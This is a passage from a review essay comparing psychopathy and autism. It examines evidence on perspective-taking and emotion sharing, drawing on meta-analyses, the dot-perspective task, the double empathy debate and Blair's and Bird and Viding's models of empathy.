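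The two studies differ in the children's age and sex and in the questionnaires used, and Pijper and colleagues' measure of callous traits was not very consistent across items. With 49 boys, the result could also be due to chance. Gillespie and colleagues found a third pattern among students. Those who combined high autistic traits with callous and manipulative traits were worse at reading beliefs and intentions, but had no extra difficulty reading feelings.

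Estimates of how many autistic people have marked callous traits vary just as much. Leno and colleagues used a cut-off that should pick out about 6 per cent of the general population. They found 22 per cent of autistic adolescents above it in one sample and 51 per cent in another, though the two samples completed different questionnaires. The autistic boys in Rogers and colleagues' study had average callous scores, even though the researchers chose them for their aggression. Maguire and colleagues found no callous-unemotional scale validated for autistic children. These scales count a lack of visible emotion as a callous trait, so an autistic boy who feels sorry for someone but doesn't show it can get a high score.

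## Working out what others think and feel

Most studies comparing the two conditions gave perspective-taking a single score, but it involves several steps, and a person can fail at any of them. The friend at dinner first has to notice that the smile came late. Next, the friend has to wonder why, which people don't always do. The friend, who may be enjoying the evening, then has to set that mood aside and infer that the woman has lost her job and would rather not talk about it. Finally, the friend has to act on that conclusion, perhaps by changing the subject.

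These steps can overlap, and most tests cover more than one. Reading the Mind in the Eyes mainly tests whether people notice cues and can name them. The false-belief story supplies all the cues, but children have to set aside what they know about the marble. Hardly any tests cover what people do once they have worked out what someone thinks or feels. Psychopathy or autism might therefore affect one step without affecting another.

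### Accuracy in psychopathy

The belief that people with psychopathy have no trouble reading others came from a few small studies of offenders. In 1996, Blair and colleagues asked 25 offenders with psychopathy and 25 without to interpret what characters in short stories thought and meant, and the two groups did about equally well. Richell and colleagues found the same in 2003 when they gave the Eyes test to 19 men with psychopathy and 18 without. Nentjes and colleagues later gave it to 39 offenders with psychopathy and 37 without, limited how long the men could look at the photographs, and still found no overall deficit.

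Failing to find a difference in a small sample doesn't show that there is none. In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants, including the studies by Jones and colleagues and Lockwood and colleagues. All the studies used tests with right and wrong answers. Song and colleagues excluded autistic participants, people with intellectual disabilities, and tests that only required naming basic facial expressions.

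People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on tests of working out what others think and feel, with a pooled correlation of *r* = −0.126. This corresponds to 1.6 per cent of the variation in scores, or a *d* of about 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of people low in psychopathy would outscore the average person high in it. The table shows how the correlation varied with the test and the participants.

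| Studies | Number of studies | Pooled *r* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Inferring thoughts | 11 | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Inferring feelings | 25 | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
| Adults | 26 | −0.147 | −0.198 to −0.097 |
| Children and adolescents | 11 | −0.111 | −0.181 to −0.041 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | 14 | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
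| Community | 19 | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Tests that meet stricter criteria | 19 | −0.112 | −0.179 to −0.045 |
| Other tests | 29 | −0.135 | −0.188 to −0.081 |

The estimated link between psychopathy and difficulty inferring thoughts is slightly stronger than the one for feelings, but the two don't differ significantly (p = .70). This doesn't support Blair's suggestion that psychopathy might make it harder to infer feelings while largely sparing the ability to infer thoughts. The link between psychopathy and these difficulties was no weaker in adults than in children, which counts against the idea that people with psychopathic traits catch up around puberty.

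The stricter criteria require a test to make people represent someone else's mental state and distinguish it from their own. Neither the Eyes test nor the moving triangles test meets them. But tests that do meet them gave much the same result as the others, so poor tests can't fully explain the deficit.

Only the comparison between types of psychopathic trait reached significance (p = .037). Interpersonal and affective traits correlated with performance at −0.130 and lifestyle and antisocial traits at −0.112, a difference too small to matter much.

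The standard claim is mainly about people with severe psychopathy, and for them the evidence is weakest. Researchers mostly study them in prisons and secure hospitals. The confidence interval for studies in those settings runs from a deficit almost twice the overall estimate to a slight advantage, so these studies alone don't rule out normal performance. Song and colleagues still conclude that the link is consistent across settings, because the difference between settings wasn't significant.

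A deficit this small is easy to miss. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and for a correlation of −0.126 the median power of the 42 studies was only about 22 per cent. A study with 50 participants, the number Blair and colleagues tested in 1996, has roughly that power, so nearly four out of five such studies would miss the effect. Song and colleagues calculate that 80 per cent power would require 388 participants. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2021), in *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, found that psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately 107 imprisoned women understood other people's emotions, but even a study of that size has only about 36 per cent power to detect the pooled correlation.

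Perspective-taking is probably not intact in psychopathy, but it would be further from the truth to call psychopathy a disorder of perspective-taking. In the meta-analyses that Song and colleagues cite, the correlations between perspective-taking difficulties and other conditions are about 0.5 for schizophrenia, 0.30 for bipolar disorder, 0.28 for depression and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Depression is not generally considered to be mainly a failure to understand other minds, even though its correlation is more than twice as strong as that for psychopathy. Song and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may not be a core part of psychopathy.

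The deficit may not be specific to understanding minds. Song and colleagues did not test whether IQ explained it, and the results varied between studies much more than expected by chance. Someone who is bored or doesn't care what a fictional character feels can also lose marks despite having the ability.

However, people can reach a normal score in different ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two brain-scanning studies in which people with psychopathy or callous-unemotional traits inferred others' feelings as well as controls did but showed different brain activity. In one, by Sebastian and colleagues, adolescents with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits had a weaker amygdala response. But the analysis covered the whole of each trial, including the moment when the picture appeared, so the weaker response may have been part of the adolescents'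 own emotional reaction to the picture and unrelated to working out what a character felt.

### What manipulation requires

A popular argument for intact perspective-taking is that people with psychopathy must be good at knowing what others think, because they deceive and exploit others, and deception requires that knowledge.

The assumption that people with psychopathy manipulate others well is questionable. Raters using the Psychopathy Checklist score people for lying and conning whether or not they succeed, and many people with high scores are in prison. Song and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits may rely on shallow flattery or on assumptions about what others think, without really understanding the person they are targeting. They note that these attempts at manipulation can look exaggerated or insincere, and call for research on how often the attempts succeed.

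Many methods of manipulation also need little insight into the particular victim. A swindler who tells the same story to fifty people needs only one of them to believe it, and threats work on almost anyone. Lying takes some perspective-taking, since the liar has to realise that the victim doesn't know the truth, but most children can do this by the time they start school. A deficit of *d* = 0.25 would leave almost everyone able to do it. Manipulation is therefore evidence that people with psychopathy have a basic grasp of other minds, but not that their grasp is normal, let alone unusually good.

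Some evidence suggests that people with certain psychopathic traits are better at working out what others think and feel. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 adults, mostly young women, a 15-minute film about four friends who meet for dinner. The film stopped for 45 questions about what the characters thought, felt or intended. Participants could go wrong by reading too much into a character or too little. Those who scored higher for "meanness", a scale that covers callousness and exploitation of others, made fewer mistakes overall and were less likely to read too much into the characters. In an earlier study by Sharp and Vanwoerden, however, adolescents with more callous traits were more likely to read too much into others.

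The meanness scores in the newer study look unusually high for healthy volunteers, though, averaging 44 on a scale that stops at 57. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that the scores were higher than in some other community samples, and cite one with an average of 36. The scale may have been scored backwards. If so, meanness went with more mistakes, and the result agrees with the meta-analysis. That is only a guess, but the finding needs to be replicated before it can count for much against 42 studies.

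### Taking a perspective without being asked

Tests like these mostly measure ability, because participants are told to work out what someone thinks. In a 2018 study of 106 imprisoned men, Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers instead looked at the tendency to do this without being told to.

They used a dot-counting task in which a computer-generated figure, the avatar, stands in a room facing one of the side walls, with dots on one or both of those walls. The participant can see all the dots, but the avatar can see only those in front of it. On each trial, the participant learns whether to judge from their own viewpoint or the avatar's, sees a number, and says as fast as possible whether it matches the number of dots visible from that viewpoint. If there is one dot in front of the avatar and one behind it, the matching number is two from the participant's viewpoint and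 one from the avatar's.

Most people find such a mismatch difficult whichever view they are judging. When they judge what the avatar sees, their own view slows them down, which researchers call egocentric interference. When they judge what they themselves see, the avatar's view slows them down, by about 50 milliseconds in the original version of the task. This altercentric interference suggests that people take in what the avatar sees without meaning to, since the avatar's view is irrelevant to the question.

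The men high in psychopathy judged the avatar's view accurately when asked to, and their own view interfered with those judgements as much as it did for other men. But they didn't show the usual altercentric interference, and men who showed less of it tended to have more assault charges. In a Yale University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers said that people with psychopathy seem to consider others' thoughts only when it serves a particular goal. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, cites Drayton and colleagues' further suggestion that someone who doesn't take in other people's perspectives unprompted may avoid having to deal with the emotional consequences of hurting them.

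This would reconcile good test scores with callous behaviour. But it assumes that altercentric interference comes from tracking what the avatar sees, which many psychologists doubt. The avatar's head and body point towards one wall, so they may direct attention there just as an arrow would. When the avatar faces all the dots, the participant's attention goes to all of them. When some dots are behind the avatar, the participant has to look back for them, which takes time. Researchers have found similar interference after replacing the avatar with an arrow or a desk fan.

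Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, reversed the order of the task so that participants saw the room before the number. Participants responded to the number in the middle of the screen, with nothing beside it to direct their attention. In the first of four experiments, the avatar's view slowed people by only about 15 milliseconds, and this effect did not reappear in the other three. People still made more errors when the avatar saw a different number of dots, but this also happened with arrows, and only when participants had to keep switching between the two viewpoints. Gardner and Thorn attribute the errors to the difficulty of switching, and name Drayton and colleagues' work on psychopathy among the research that their findings call into question.

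Other evidence suggests that the interference does involve mentalizing. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which the interference was strongest with a human figure and correlated with self-reported perspective-taking only with that figure. In another experiment, white participants took on the view of a white avatar more often than that of a black one. If the avatar only directed attention as an arrow does, its race shouldn't matter, although people may pay more attention to some faces than to others.

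A more direct test is to block the avatar's view, which should remove the interference if people are tracking what it sees. Experiments with barriers or opaque goggles have produced conflicting results. In one, reported in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* (Conway, Lee and colleagues, 2016), the interference remained even when the avatar couldn't see the dots. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports no interference in a simpler version of the task for children and adults.

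Nobody seems to have replicated the finding in another group of offenders. A student project, *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, set out to repeat the test in the general population and could cite only Drayton and colleagues' study as precedent.

If the avatar does work like an arrow, the men high in psychopathy were less distracted by a cue irrelevant to their task. The difference would then lie in noticing cues, not in representing what someone else sees. That could still matter outside the laboratory, because a person who doesn't follow other people's gaze will miss much of what concerns those people. Gillespie and Abu-Akel also cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits pay less attention to the parts of a face that convey emotion. On either reading, the difference arises before the inference, and a test that directs attention to the relevant cues will tend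 to hide it.

### Autistic people's performance

Early research on autism found a much larger deficit. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith told 20 autistic children the story of Sally and Anne, and 16 of them said that Sally would look where the marble really was. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 got the answer right, as did 23 of 27 typically developing children. The autistic children had the highest average mental age of the three groups, so a general intellectual delay couldn't easily explain the result. Baron-Cohen later called the supposed deficit "mind-blindness".

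Even in that study, four autistic children passed. Several later teams did not find a difference between autistic and non-autistic children on false-belief tests, and children who fail may have trouble with the language of the question. The test also doesn't distinguish a child who doesn't understand that beliefs can be false from one who does but can't set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is.

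The test with moving triangles gives a better idea of the size of the difference. In 2021, Alexander Wilson pooled results from more than 3,000 people and found that autistic people did moderately worse on average. They also had some difficulty with clips in which the triangles weren't meant to have thoughts or intentions, so part of the gap may reflect how people follow or describe moving shapes. The rest is probably still larger than the deficit in psychopathy, although the two estimates come from different mixtures of tests.

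Autistic people vary widely around that average. In several large samples, including some tested by Baron-Cohen's group, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of autistic participants scored in the normal range or above. Some of these results come from tests with serious flaws, such as the Eyes test, so the percentages are rough. But the term "mind-blindness" clearly misdescribes a group in which around half do about as well as everyone else.

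Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, used a test that compares viewers' answers with the speaker's own ratings instead of majority opinion. They filmed students talking about emotional events in their lives and had each student rate how positive or negative they had felt. Viewers watched 16 clips, each about a minute long, and continuously rated how the speaker seemed to be feeling. A viewer's score was the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

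Vilas and colleagues found no significant difference between 27 autistic adolescents, 27 typically developing ones and 17 with behavioural difficulties in telling good feelings from bad ones. Maguire and colleagues' review reports lower perspective-taking in both clinical groups in this study, but that result came from a questionnaire. With groups this small, Vilas and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference, and their task covers only a small part of understanding someone. Still, the autistic adolescents described themselves as worse at perspective-taking than their performance would suggest.

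Some autistic people's mistakes also don't look like a failure to think about other people's minds. In Gillespie and Abu-Akel's film test, participants with more autistic traits tended to read too much into the characters, whereas someone who didn't think about minds at all would presumably read too little.

Autistic people may differ more in what they do unprompted. In a 2009 study, Atsushi Senju and colleagues showed adults a film in which an actor had a false belief about where an object was. Non-autistic adults tended to look in advance at where the actor would wrongly search. Adults with Asperger syndrome didn't, even though they passed ordinary false-belief tests. As with the dot task, the method has since been called into question, because other researchers have often failed to reproduce these anticipatory glances in non-autistic people.

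The dot task has given mixed results in autism. Doi and colleagues reported in 2020 that autistic men did not automatically take in the avatar's view. But *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a study of about 290 adolescents, found no significant association between autistic-like experiences and altercentric interference (p = .59).

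Many autistic people describe using explicit reasoning to work out what others seem to pick up without effort. A late smile might remind them of a rule, for instance that people who pause before saying they are fine often aren't. Lucy Livingston and colleagues found in 2019 that some autistic adolescents had good social skills despite doing badly on perspective-taking tests. They had higher verbal IQs and better executive function (the abilities used to plan and switch between tasks) than adolescents who did equally badly on the tests but had poorer social skills. They also reported more anxiety, and compensating for their difficulties probably contributes to it.

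Explicit reasoning also works best when there is time for it. Vilas and colleagues cite studies in which autistic adolescents and adults could infer people's thoughts and feelings from a structured conversation but did worse than controls when the conversation was less predictable. This suggests that many autistic people understand that others have their own beliefs, but have more trouble inferring those beliefs quickly when the cues are less predictable.

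Researchers have described people with either condition as able to take another's perspective when asked, but less likely than others to do so spontaneously. The evidence for this weaker spontaneous tendency is shaky in both conditions. If it holds up, the reasons may still differ in ways that an accuracy score can't show. An autistic person may want to understand others but find it hard work, while someone with psychopathy may find it fairly easy but see no point in it.

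### The double empathy problem

In tests of perspective-taking, a misunderstanding counts as one person's mistake. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, argued in 2012 that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people are often mutual. He called this the double empathy problem and defined it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". Autistic and non-autistic people express themselves differently and take different things for granted, so each misreads the other. Because most people aren't autistic, non-autistic people's misreadings go unnoticed, while clinicians count those of autistic people as symptoms.

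Two predictions follow. Non-autistic people should have trouble reading autistic people, and autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people.

Evidence supports the first prediction. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults move two triangles to act out mental states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental states when the person moving the triangles was autistic. Under the usual interpretation of the triangles test, this would mean the non-autistic viewers had a deficit. Non-autistic people also tend to form less favourable impressions of autistic people from recorded conversations.

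The evidence for the second prediction is less consistent. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, who repeated it to the next, and so on. Chains of autistic people passed on as much detail as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. This fits Milton's account well, but the study had only 72 participants. In their larger version with 311 people, published in 2025, the mixed chains did just as well as the others. Both experiments count against a general autistic deficit in passing on information, but the larger one does not support the idea that mixing the two groups makes communication worse.

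Many autistic people say they find it easier to be with other autistic people, and some experiments have found better rapport in autistic pairs than in mixed pairs. Rapport may follow a different pattern from success at passing on a story, which is a different skill from knowing what someone feels.

In a 2024 critique, Livingston and colleagues called Milton's theory and its evidence "precarious". They object that his definition refers to reciprocity and shared understanding without using any recognised definition of empathy. Researchers therefore can't tell which measure would test the theory, and results on rapport, mimicry or emotion recognition could all seem to support it. Livingston and colleagues also point to studies in which autistic people had trouble understanding each other, and they consider interviews and personal accounts insufficient support. They warn that applying the theory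 in services before it has better evidence could harm autistic people.

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that this is a double standard. Researchers who assume an empathy deficit in autism have no agreed definition either, and in a review Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. The usual measures also rely on non-autistic ideas of how empathy looks. For example, if a researcher takes eye contact as a sign of engagement, an autistic person who listens better while looking away will seem less empathic. Bollen and van Grunsven argue that autistic people's reports of their own empathy are also evidence, and that the deficit view has itself done harm by portraying them as lacking empathy.

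Many of the questionnaires and tests used to support the standard claim that autism involves a deficit would not meet the standards that Livingston and colleagues set for Milton's theory. This weakens the case for a deficit, but it isn't evidence for the mismatch Milton proposes, and both accounts could be partly wrong.

Bollen and van Grunsven's explanation of the unfavourable results is less convincing. Autistic people grow up among non-autistic people, and many learn to mask, or hide their autistic behaviour. Bollen and van Grunsven suggest that these habits may carry over into conversations between autistic people and make them harder. That may well be true, but if easy conversations between autistic people support the theory and difficult ones reflect masking, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. A fairer test would measure masking separately and check whether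 autistic pairs who mask less understand each other better.

The double empathy problem also can't easily explain everything that autistic people find difficult. Sally's belief about the marble depends on what she saw, not on whether she expresses herself in an autistic or a non-autistic way. An autistic child who understands the question but answers it wrong has a difficulty that a mismatch of styles doesn't explain. The theory is much more plausible for faces, tone of voice and conversation, where the right answer depends on how a particular person shows what they feel.

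Most studies of autistic pairs have involved adults who speak fluently. Roughly three in ten autistic people have an intellectual disability, and many autistic children speak little or not at all. There is very little evidence on whether people in these two groups also find other autistic people easier to understand.

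## Feeling what others feel

Emotion sharing, like perspective-taking, involves several steps. The friend at dinner first has to notice that something is wrong. The friend's body and brain then have to respond, perhaps with a sinking stomach. Next, the friend has to become aware of feeling low, and then realise that the feeling comes from the woman across the table and not from a bad week at work. Someone who misses the late smile has nothing to respond to. Someone who responds but can't tell what they are feeling may think the food gave them a tight stomach. Someone who takes on the woman's gloom without realising where it came from has only caught her mood, which psychologists call emotional contagion.

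Researchers check the first step with emotion recognition tests, the second with skin sensors and brain scanners, and the last two mostly by asking people how they feel. A person who reports feeling nothing could have failed at any step.

### Blair's account of distress and aggression

In 1995 Blair proposed that most people have what he called a violence inhibition mechanism. He took the idea from ethologists, who had observed that when an animal losing a fight makes a gesture of submission, such as baring its throat, the winner usually stops attacking. Blair suggested that seeing a sad or frightened face, or hearing crying, has a similar effect on humans, causing unpleasant arousal and interrupting whatever they are doing.

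The mechanism also explains how children could learn not to hurt others. Suppose a boy grabs a toy from his sister and she bursts into tears. Her crying makes him feel bad. After this happens a few times, he connects grabbing with the bad feeling, and the thought of grabbing is enough to put him off. A boy who doesn't react to crying never makes the connection. He can know that his sister is sad and still have no feeling that holds him back. Blair thought that this happens in psychopathy.

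The response doesn't require perspective-taking, since the boy doesn't need to know what his sister believes or why she wants the toy. Blair could therefore predict that autistic children would respond to distress even if they had trouble working out what other people think.

The boy's unpleasant arousal is not quite emotion sharing, because his sister is sad and he is alarmed. He has reacted to her feeling without necessarily feeling it himself. Distress also doesn't always inhibit violence. Exhausted parents sometimes shake a baby because it is crying, which suggests that the same arousal can lead to aggression as well as restraint.

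Another difficulty is that a person may not react to someone's distress because they didn't notice it. In 2006 Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with many callous-unemotional traits were poor at recognising fearful faces, but the deficit disappeared when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. Some apparent coldness may therefore arise because a child doesn't look at other people's eyes. However, the experiment tested only recognition, so it doesn't show whether the boys felt anything when they recognised the fear.

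### Bird and Viding's model

Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding set out the steps more fully in 2014 in their self-to-other model of empathy. One system classifies emotional cues such as faces and tones of voice. Another works out what people are likely to feel in a given situation, such as losing a job. Both feed into a system that represents the person's own emotional state. A further system represents what other people think and feel. A "self-other switch" moves the focus from the person's own situation to someone else's, so that the resulting feeling is linked to the other person, and without this switch the result is emotional contagion.

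Bird and Viding argue that people learn to link cues with feelings. A toddler who falls feels pain and hears their own crying at the same time. Later, the sound of another child crying brings back some of the pain. Caregivers strengthen these links when they copy a baby's expressions, because the baby then sees a sad face while feeling sad.

In this model, people can have low empathy for different reasons. In psychopathy, the main problem would be in the emotional response. A child who feels little fear or distress would have little of either to re-experience when another child cries. In alexithymia, people would have trouble representing their own emotional states in general. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* (Kimmig, Burger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the model as holding that autism does not directly impair the ability to share feelings. Autistic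 people may share less because they miss facial and vocal cues or pay less attention to them.

The model therefore predicts that autistic people without alexithymia should share others' feelings normally if they receive the emotional information in a form they can use. People with psychopathy should still respond weakly.

### Bodily responses to distress

Blair and colleagues tested the first account in 1997 by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person becomes aroused and their sweat glands become more active. They showed slides to 18 imprisoned men with psychopathy and 18 without. Some slides showed people in distress, such as a crying face, some were threatening, such as a pointed gun, and others were neutral. The men with psychopathy responded less than the others to the distress slides, but the groups didn't differ on the threatening or neutral ones.

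In 1999 Blair repeated the method with autistic children and, for comparison, children with learning difficulties and typically developing children. All three groups responded more to distress slides than to neutral ones. Unlike the other two groups, the autistic children did not respond more to threatening slides than to neutral ones. In another study that year, children with psychopathic tendencies responded weakly to both distress and threat.

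These results fit Blair's prediction that psychopathy weakens the response to distress and autism leaves it intact. They are better evidence than questionnaires in one respect, because few people can control how much they sweat. But skin conductance measures how aroused someone is, not what they feel. A crying face could make one child sad and another irritated, yet produce the same trace in both. The slides also direct the viewer's attention to a face, which bypasses the step where, according to Bird and Viding, autistic people are most likely to have trouble.

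Each group also had just 18 men, and a study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, nearly *d* = 1. The contrast between psychopathy and autism again rests on separate studies, one of men and the other of children.

The results for autism also leave open whether autistic people's bodies respond typically to others in general. A meta-analysis, *Autonomic nervous system responses to social stimuli among autistic individuals* (2024), concludes that autistic people regulate bodily arousal differently in social situations, and recommends further research on the parasympathetic system, which calms the body.

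### Sharing on request

If people with psychopathy lacked the ability to share feelings, asking them to try should make little difference. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues, including Keysers and Gazzola, tested this with 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 controls. In the scanner, participants watched films of two hands interacting, such as one caressing, hitting or pushing away the other. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions responded to direct experience.

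When participants simply watched the films, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls. The researchers then asked everyone to watch again and try to feel what one of the people in the films was feeling. The difference between the groups became much smaller but did not disappear.

Keysers and Gazzola took this as evidence that psychopathy reduces the propensity to share feelings more than the ability. In their view, most people respond to a stranger's pain whether they want to or not, while a person with psychopathy may do so only on purpose. This would help explain how someone can be charming and attentive one moment and indifferent to suffering the next. It would also change the aim of treatment, since there would be no point in teaching people a skill they already have but rarely use.

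The result is also a problem for Blair's account, because a person who can produce a fairly normal response at will doesn't simply lack the mechanism that produces it. Blair could reply that a film of a slapped hand differs from a crying face, and that a response somebody has to choose won't stop them from hitting anyone. The child in Blair's example still wouldn't learn from his sister's tears if he responded to them only when asked.

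An experiment by Jean Decety and colleagues, also published in 2013, suggests that the ability is less normal. They showed 121 imprisoned men pictures of painful accidents to hands and feet, and asked them to imagine the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else. Men high in psychopathy showed a typical brain response when they imagined their own pain. When they imagined another person's pain, their responses were atypical, and the amygdala responded less in men with more of the interpersonal and affective traits. These men, too, had been told to imagine how another person felt, but the instruction did not produce a typical response.

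Meffert and colleagues' offenders may have followed the instruction by imagining that the hand was their own, which would reconcile the two experiments. Imagining this would activate the regions involved in their own experience without their feeling anything for the person in the film. That would be a fairly limited form of sharing, although ordinary people may do much the same when asked to empathise. The instruction could also have reduced the gap just by making the offenders pay closer attention to the screen.

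Brain scans of 18 offenders are not a firm basis for choosing between these readings. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 scanning studies of adults. Of 1,573 tests for a link between psychopathy and the middle part of the frontal lobes, 85.4 per cent showed no significant result, and the significant results were scattered widely across the region. The review covered all kinds of tasks, and some of the regions usually linked to sharing pain lie outside the area it examined. But it included the anterior cingulate cortex, which commonly responds to other people's pain and which several theories of psychopathy treat as important. Deming and colleagues also note that one earlier meta-analysis found another part of the area overactive in psychopathy, while a second found it underactive.

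### Sharing in conversation

People mostly share feelings with someone they are talking to. In a 2026 study in *Cognition and Emotion*, Matthias Burghart and colleagues had 41 pairs of people in New Zealand talk about good and bad events in their lives and about their regrets. About half the pairs already knew each other, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*. Each pair had four six-minute conversations while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Participants then watched a recording and used a mouse to rate, moment by moment, how strong their own emotions had been. They watched it again to rate how strong the other person's emotions had been.

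This measured two parts of empathy separately. A person had read the other's emotions accurately if their ratings of those emotions matched the other's own ratings. The two had shared emotions if each person's ratings of their own emotions rose and fell with the other's.

Psychopathic traits were unrelated to accuracy. People who scored higher on self-centred impulsivity shared less of the other person's feelings, and the skin responses of those who scored higher on coldheartedness tended to match the other person's less closely. Heart rates did not synchronise within pairs at all, so they could not show a difference related to these traits.

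The study improves on those that used photographs, and its results fit the standard claim. But participants rated only how strong their emotions were. If one person becomes very sad while telling a story and the other becomes very angry on hearing it, their ratings match although their feelings differ. Impulsivity predicted less sharing and coldheartedness predicted weaker matching of skin responses, which is odd, because coldheartedness should predict both if both measures reflect a single emotional deficit. With three traits, several outcomes and only 41 pairs, one or two links could easily appear by chance. Burghart and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The absence of a link with accuracy is also weak evidence, because a study this small would usually miss a slight deficit in perspective-taking.

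### Two verdicts on psychopathy

The two most extensive reviews reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) pooled 477 records with 142,692 participants. Groups high in psychopathy scored lower on affective empathy by *g* = 0.40 and on cognitive empathy by *g* = 0.22. Groups chosen for antisocial behaviour had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (*g* = 0.43) than in affective empathy (*g* = 0.11).

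If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.40 means that about 66 per cent of people low in psychopathy report or show more affective empathy than the average person high in it. The difference is clear, but it does not mean that people high in psychopathy lack affective empathy altogether. The figure for cognitive empathy is close to the *d* of about 0.25 from the meta-analysis of performance tests. The reverse pattern in antisocial groups suggests that breaking rules and hurting people are not in themselves signs of low affective empathy.

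The link was strongest for callous and unemotional traits, whose correlations with affective empathy ranged from −0.34 to −0.46. Traits closer to antisocial behaviour correlated more weakly with both kinds of empathy (−0.03 to −0.21). Boldness, meaning social confidence and a lack of fear, was unrelated to cognitive empathy (*r* = 0.03).

*Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 66 studies with 5,711 participants, all assessed with a version of the Psychopathy Checklist. Of the 1,672 results reported in the studies, only 182 (10.89 per cent) were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded there is little evidence that people with psychopathy, as the checklist defines it, differ from other people in empathy. They also warned courts and clinicians not to infer from checklist scores that someone lacks empathy.

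Larsen and colleagues' review included only people assessed with the checklist, mostly offenders, whereas Campos and colleagues' review also included people from the general population who filled in questionnaires. Prison studies usually compare men high in psychopathy with other prisoners, so if both groups have impaired empathy, the comparison won't show the impairment. But this explains the lack of a difference in cognitive empathy better than the lack of one in affective empathy, because antisocial groups have almost normal affective empathy by Campos and colleagues' figures.

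The measures probably matter more, because outside prisons the same person often fills in questionnaires about both psychopathy and empathy, and the two overlap in content. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023), for example, explicitly includes deficient empathy in its definition of "meanness", one of the traits in a widely used model of psychopathy. The checklist avoids having one person fill in both forms, but lack of empathy still counts towards the score.

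Campos, Rocha and Barbosa also note that research on this question relies heavily on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which has no scale for emotion sharing. Much of the "affective empathy" in the pooled figure must therefore be concern or personal distress. Larsen and colleagues' review includes tests in which people name the emotion on a face, which someone can do without feeling anything. A large number of normal scores on such tests would be weak evidence of normal emotion sharing.

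The reviews differ most in how they combine results. Campos and colleagues estimated the average effect size, while Larsen and colleagues counted how many results were significant. A count treats *p* = .06 the same as *p* = .90 and doesn't show whether most of the non-significant results point in the same direction. If 20 small studies each find a modest deficit that falls just short of significance, a count gives 20 non-significant results, but pooling them may give strong evidence of a deficit.

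But low statistical power can explain only part of the gap. The studies in Larsen and colleagues' review had an average of about 87 participants. If each compared two equal groups and the true difference was *d* = 0.40, about 45 per cent of the results should have been significant. A true difference of 0.22 would make about 17 per cent significant, and no difference would make 5 per cent significant by chance. The actual figure was 10.89 per cent, about what one would expect from a difference of 0.15. This estimate is rough because the studies varied in size and contributed an average of 25 results each, many of them from the same people. But it suggests that the deficit in checklist samples is smaller than the pooled estimate, though not necessarily zero.

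Larsen and colleagues have good reasons for not pooling the results. More than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely, and more than a fifth of the results were not reported. A meta-analysis would have had to exclude or estimate about half of the results. Since researchers are more likely to leave out results that aren't significant, pooling the rest would probably exaggerate the deficit. The same problem may affect Campos and colleagues' figures.

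The review also found that high-powered studies had a higher share of non-significant results (89.29 per cent) than low-powered ones (81.45 per cent). If the deficit were real and similar across studies, those with more power should have found it more often. This suggests that some positive findings in small studies are flukes that were published because they were significant.

Total scores can also hide real links. In a study of healthy men, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues found that callous and manipulative traits were linked to weaker brain responses to other people's pain, while impulsive and antisocial traits were linked to stronger ones. Each link appeared only after the researchers controlled for the other set of traits. A total score adds the two sets together, so it may show no link. The same could happen in prisoners, but opposite links that appear only after such adjustments need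 to be replicated before researchers rely on them much.

The safest conclusion is that people with callous traits describe themselves as less moved by others, and that tests suggest a smaller difference than these self-reports do. Larsen and colleagues are right that a court can learn very little from a high checklist score about what a particular prisoner can feel. But their count does not show that psychopathy leaves emotion sharing intact, because many of the tests didn't measure it and those that did were often too weak to detect a small deficit.

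### Sharing in autism

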